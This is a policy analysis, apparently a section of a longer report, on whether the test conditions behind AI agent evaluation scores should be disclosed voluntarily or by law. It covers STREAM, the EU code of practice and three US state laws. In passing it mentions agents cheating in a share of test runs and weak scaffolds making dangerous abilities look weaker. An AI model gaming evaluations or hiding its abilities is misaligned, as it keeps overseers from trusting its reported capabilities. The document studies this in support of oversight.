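The best argument that voluntary standards have changed reporting is that developers respond when outsiders ask specific questions and publish the answers. In the 2025 transparency index, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on about 19 indicators each after they saw their first grades, and the average score rose by almost ten points. OpenAI explained its changes to ProtocolQA before STREAM came out, which shows that developers can also report a condition well without a standard. The September cards contain much that readers can use, especially Anthropic's results with different safeguards.

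The fields that matter most for agents were nearly empty in every baseline. None of the three STREAM-graded cards gave enough detail about elicitation, and none of the eight agent papers reported its costs. New proposals are also appearing faster than evidence that the old ones work. *EvalCards* (2025), a reporting format unrelated to Evaluation Cards, acknowledges that "its usefulness remains to be established". Reuel and colleagues complain that most such formats are still only proposals.

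These arguments are compatible. Reports have probably improved in places, and there is fairly good evidence that the transparency index led to some new disclosures. There is no comparable evidence for STREAM or for any of the lists written for agents. That doesn't suggest they failed, since STREAM has been out for little more than a year and most of the agent lists for only a few months.

Learning more about STREAM's effect would take little work. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in June, includes the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, the test on which o3's card at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria. Two people who had no part in writing STREAM could grade the new entry with the published rubric and compare the results. One test from one developer wouldn't be enough, but grading a dozen cards this way, with the hacking tests as a comparison, would provide the first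 real measurement of the standard's effect.

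## Whether disclosure should be compulsory

Under a voluntary standard, developers decide for themselves what to disclose. The argument for a legal rule rests on four premises:

- Readers draw wrong conclusions from scores published without their conditions.
- Developers gain by leaving the conditions out.
- Voluntary standards don't take that gain away.
- A legal rule could.

The last is the hardest to defend, partly because the rules that lawmakers have written so far barely mention test conditions.

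### Why voluntary disclosure may not be enough

Good evidence shows that evaluation conditions change scores, but readers may ignore these conditions even when developers publish them. Anthropic reported the safeguards and the kind of environment behind its browser results, yet a headline still suggested that Opus 5 might have solved the problem. A disclosure rule would not have prevented that, but journalists, officials and rival testers can correct a misleading claim only if the conditions are available.

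It is less clear whether developers gain from omissions. Wan and colleagues think they do, because customers respond to good scores and not to the details behind them. But Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions in benchmark papers and no false statements. If testers simply forget to report details, automatic logging would be an easier remedy than a law.

There is a case for compulsory disclosure even if no developer is hiding anything, because disclosure takes up staff time just before a release and brings the developer almost no benefit. Omitting the conditions can also help a developer, whether it wants a high score or a low one. Generous conditions make a coding agent look better, while a small budget or a poor scaffold can make a dangerous ability look weak.

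Most customers don't know which evaluation conditions to look for, so they can't push developers to disclose them by treating every missing condition as bad news. If they could, then in theory developers with respectable conditions would disclose them to avoid suspicion, and only those with the worst conditions would stay silent.

There is still little evidence on whether voluntary standards work, but some lawmakers have already decided that reporting should be mandatory. California's SB 53 includes a finding that not all developers report consistently and sufficiently, and it calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" (AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's legislature adopted almost the same finding. These findings are political judgements rather than measurements, and neither mentions the conditions of agent tests.

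### Objections to a rule

#### Immature methods

Methods for testing agents change quickly, and laws are slow to amend. For example, a law that had required a token limit per response would already be out of date for agents. A rule can avoid much of this problem by requiring developers to disclose how they tested rather than prescribing how to test. A statement that an agent had 2 million tokens per task remains true even if later testers use 100 million.

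Lawmakers can also let a more flexible body choose the fields. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter want the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, to keep issuing guidance as methods change. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services has the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

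Audits are harder to make compulsory because they need people who know how to do them. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft of SB 53 required annual audits only from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law left out the audit requirement.

#### Compliance without substance

If a disclosure duty is vague, a developer can satisfy it with a paragraph about elicitation that tells readers nothing. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without third-party verification, California may enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases.

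Regulators can make empty answers harder to give by asking for raw evaluation data. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. For an agent, these samples could be records of its runs.

Five sample records are enough to reveal common problems but not rare ones. In UK AISI's hacking tests, one model refused repeatedly in about 30% of its runs. Five random records would include at least one such run 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If an agent cheated in 1% of its runs, five records would include a case about 5% of the time, and the AI Office would need about 300 records for a 95% chance of seeing one. The code allows the Office to ask for more, so the requirement could work well if officials use that power and have time to read what they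 get.

#### Cost to small evaluators

The current rules mostly exempt small organisations. The state laws apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only those with annual revenue above $500 million must summarise their risk assessments. The chairs of the EU code assumed that its safety chapter would cover 5 to 15 companies, and the code lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports.

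A rule for everyone who publishes an agent score would be more worrying, since it would also bind university groups and non-profit evaluators. Stating the number of runs would cost them almost nothing, but they might not be able to afford to repeat every test. Any broad rule should therefore require only reporting.

#### Security

Some details of attacks and safeguards are too dangerous to publish, but a compulsory rule can require developers to give them to a regulator or auditor instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lets developers require auditors to read sensitive material on the premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. These precautions reduce the risk of a leak, but an auditor working under the strictest of them would struggle to rescore a test from its run records.

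#### Silence and small fines

A badly designed rule could reduce disclosure. The three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A cautious lawyer may conclude that a short system card is safest. Lawmakers can limit this effect by requiring developers to report evaluation results as well as the conditions, so that developers can't avoid the duty by publishing nothing.

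The penalties may also be too small to outweigh what a company gains by leaving information out. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's legislators cut their maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The embarrassment of being sued by a state's attorney general might still hurt a company more than the fine.

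### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act is binding. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that providers may demonstrate compliance by other means. A company that doesn't sign the code must still obey the Act, but it hasn't committed itself to the code's detailed list of what to report.

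Companies that sign the safety chapter must write a "Model Report" before they put a model on the market. Measure 7.3 requires the report to include all test results relevant to systemic risk and to describe how the developer ran and scored the tests, which tasks they involved, and how it elicited the model's abilities. The report must also compare scores with human baselines where these apply, and across model versions and test settings.

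| Condition | Does the Model Report have to cover it? |
|---|---|
| Scaffold | Not by name, but a description of elicitation should include it |
| Budget | Not by name, but a description of elicitation should include it |
| Attempts | Not by name, but the rule for combining them is part of how the test was scored |
| Excluded tasks | Not by name; the developer has to describe the tasks involved, but not list those it dropped |
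| Attack set | Not by name, but a description of the tests should include it |
| Safeguards | Yes: all safety mitigations, and scores across versions of the model |

The case for including scaffold and budget comes from Appendix 3.2, which governs the quality of elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the appendix requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods, suited to the model's expected use and to the people who might misuse it. Examples include adjusting scaffolding, tools, rate limits and test-time compute, which is the computation a model uses while it works. A developer could hardly describe its elicitation honestly without mentioning these, but the code does not make them separate fields, so an official can't spot an omission just by looking for a blank field.

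The phrase "all results" could limit selective reporting. A developer that published only the best of ten runs would have to report the other nine to the AI Office if they were relevant to systemic risk. However, the developer judges relevance first, and the AI Office may never learn of a run the developer left out.

The code also requires a developer to revise its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. One example is a material change in the model's abilities through more computation at run time. This requirement suits agents well, because a score at 10 million tokens per task may be a poor guide to the abilities of a product that later allows 100 million.

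Almost all of this information goes to the AI Office. It normally gets the full report by the time the model goes on sale, redacted only where national security law requires it. The public gets a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary needs to describe the results and safeguards only at a high level, and developers can remove sensitive commercial information. A company choosing between two agents would therefore get little help from the code, even if every developer followed it.

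### What the three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their own safety framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the California and New York reports as identical. The relevant passage in the Illinois law has almost the same wording.

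None of the three laws requires a developer to state the scaffold, budget, attempts, excluded tasks, attack set or safeguard settings of a test. California and Illinois encourage disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, but expressly don't require them. The laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so a score on SWE-bench would normally fall outside the required summaries.

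| Rule | What the public gets | What officials or auditors get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | A summary, if necessary for dealing with systemic risk | The full Model Report | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments and results | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | January 2027 |
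| Illinois SB 315 | The same summaries in machine-readable form; a redacted audit report | The same confidential summaries; unredacted documents for the auditor | Law takes effect January 2027; safety framework, risk summaries and audits from January 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's reports to regulators. Neither arrangement is satisfactory for agent evaluations, because Europe gives detailed information to officials, while the American states give the public very little detail.

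The developer of the invented model Corvid 2 could probably satisfy the state laws on this point by writing that the model completed 35% of 40 hacking tasks, which is below the developer's danger threshold, and that no outside evaluators took part. Readers would not learn that the agent had only 5 million tokens per task and an untuned scaffold. Under the EU code, the developer would have to use much stronger elicitation methods and explain them to the AI Office.

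If the developer also knew that a better set-up raised the score to 65%, publishing only the 35% score might break the states' ban on misleading statements. That would depend on how a court read the summary and whether the developer had acted reasonably.

All three laws allow redactions, for example to protect trade secrets, and require developers to describe what they removed and why. But a developer that only has to publish a summary will rarely have to explain why it left out elicitation details, which can have commercial value, because it can omit them without redacting anything.

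The laws could do more through the safety frameworks. Large developers have to describe how they approach national and international standards and industry best practice, and comply with what they wrote. If a developer put STREAM's criteria into its framework, a state could penalise it for ignoring them. The developer could later remove the criteria, as long as it published its reasons within 30 days. Few developers are likely to volunteer to include them, since precise commitments are easier to break than vague ones.

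#### What an audit adds

*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by another law firm, Cooley, presents the Illinois audits as a shift from requiring companies to document their risk management to requiring them to show that it works. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the developer publishes a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

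Auditors will check compliance with the law's requirements, which don't cover test conditions. An auditor could confirm that a developer summarised its hacking tests without asking about the token limit. The audit also covers the ban on misleading statements, which gives a diligent auditor a reason to compare the public summary with the underlying records. It is not yet known whether auditors will do this, since the first audits don't begin until 2028.

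The law requires machine-readable summaries, which are meant to make claims easier to verify. They are a small improvement that could matter later, because software could collect them without anyone searching through long system cards. But unless Illinois or the developers agree on a set of fields, the software will mostly collect paragraphs that are hard to compare.

### Pressure short of law

Some organisations can require disclosure without any new law by refusing to accept or produce results that lack it. Leaderboard operators have the most direct power. The operator of a SWE-bench or Terminal-Bench leaderboard can decline to list a score submitted without its scaffold, budget, number of attempts or run records. Operators can also check submissions automatically and change their requirements in a week.

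However, a developer that does not disclose its test conditions loses only its place on the leaderboard. It can still publish its score in a launch post, and a leaderboard that excludes the best-known agents may lose readers to a less demanding rival. Leaderboards also have little influence over tests of dangerous abilities.

Government buyers could go further, because a developer that refused would lose the sale. A procurement office could require bidders to disclose the conditions behind every score in a bid, and ask for run records from a sample of tasks. This would also reach companies that build agents on other developers' models. Most of these companies don't train a frontier model, so the state laws don't cover them. A buyer knows what the agent is for, so it can ask for evaluation conditions that resemble its own use. But it may keep the answers confidential, and then other customers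 would learn nothing from them.

Outside evaluators can refuse to run an evaluation unless the developer agrees to certain terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is an attempt to set shared terms, which should be more effective than leaving each evaluator to negotiate alone. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access and income is in a weak position to insist on publishing the token limit. If several evaluators insist on the same terms, the developer can't avoid them by choosing a more compliant firm, although it can still run the test itself.

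The EU code discourages developers from refusing evaluators who want to publish their test conditions. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. A developer that turned down every evaluator over publication of test conditions would have trouble arguing that its efforts were reasonable. The code also protects evaluators' control over publishing their findings when developers attach outside reports to the Model Report.

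ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, can't refuse anyone's result, but their work on AI testing could still be influential, because a buyer can put a standard into a contract and a legislator can refer to one in a law. Under the three states' safety frameworks, developers must already describe how they incorporate international standards. A testing standard that required disclosure of the token budget would therefore force them at least to explain their approach to the standard. But international standards tend to take years, because many countries and companies have to agree on them, so broad categories would probably suit ISO and IEC better than detailed fields.

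Pressure to disclose works best when a customer wants an agent or a developer wants a high place on a leaderboard. Nobody has the same leverage over a developer that reports a low score on a dangerous task, so the case for a law requiring disclosure is strongest in that case.

### How to tell whether compulsion works better

California's law has applied since January 2026, so researchers could already measure its effect. They could use the same method as for STREAM, comparing how reporting changed between 2025 and 2026 for tests of catastrophic risks, which the law covers, and for ordinary coding benchmarks, which it doesn't. But the EU's duties and STREAM arrived only a few months earlier and cover some of the same tests, so the law's effect would be hard to separate from theirs.

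If developers still omit token limits under California's law, that would also be hard to interpret, because the law requires only summaries. It would be evidence against a weak rule rather than against compulsory disclosure. A fair test needs a law that names the fields developers must disclose. New York's new office might be able to require this, if its rulemaking power extends that far. Researchers should then check whether developers gave specific answers, and whether they stopped publishing other results that the law didn't require.

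The AI Office could run a more informative comparison now by counting how many of the six conditions appear in each developer's confidential Model Report and how many appear in its public system card. If the confidential reports contain the token limits and the public cards don't, developers had the information and chose not to publish it, which would support a duty to disclose publicly. If neither document contains the limits, developers may not be recording them, and better logging software might achieve more than a fine. The AI Office could publish the totals without revealing anything useful to attackers or competitors.
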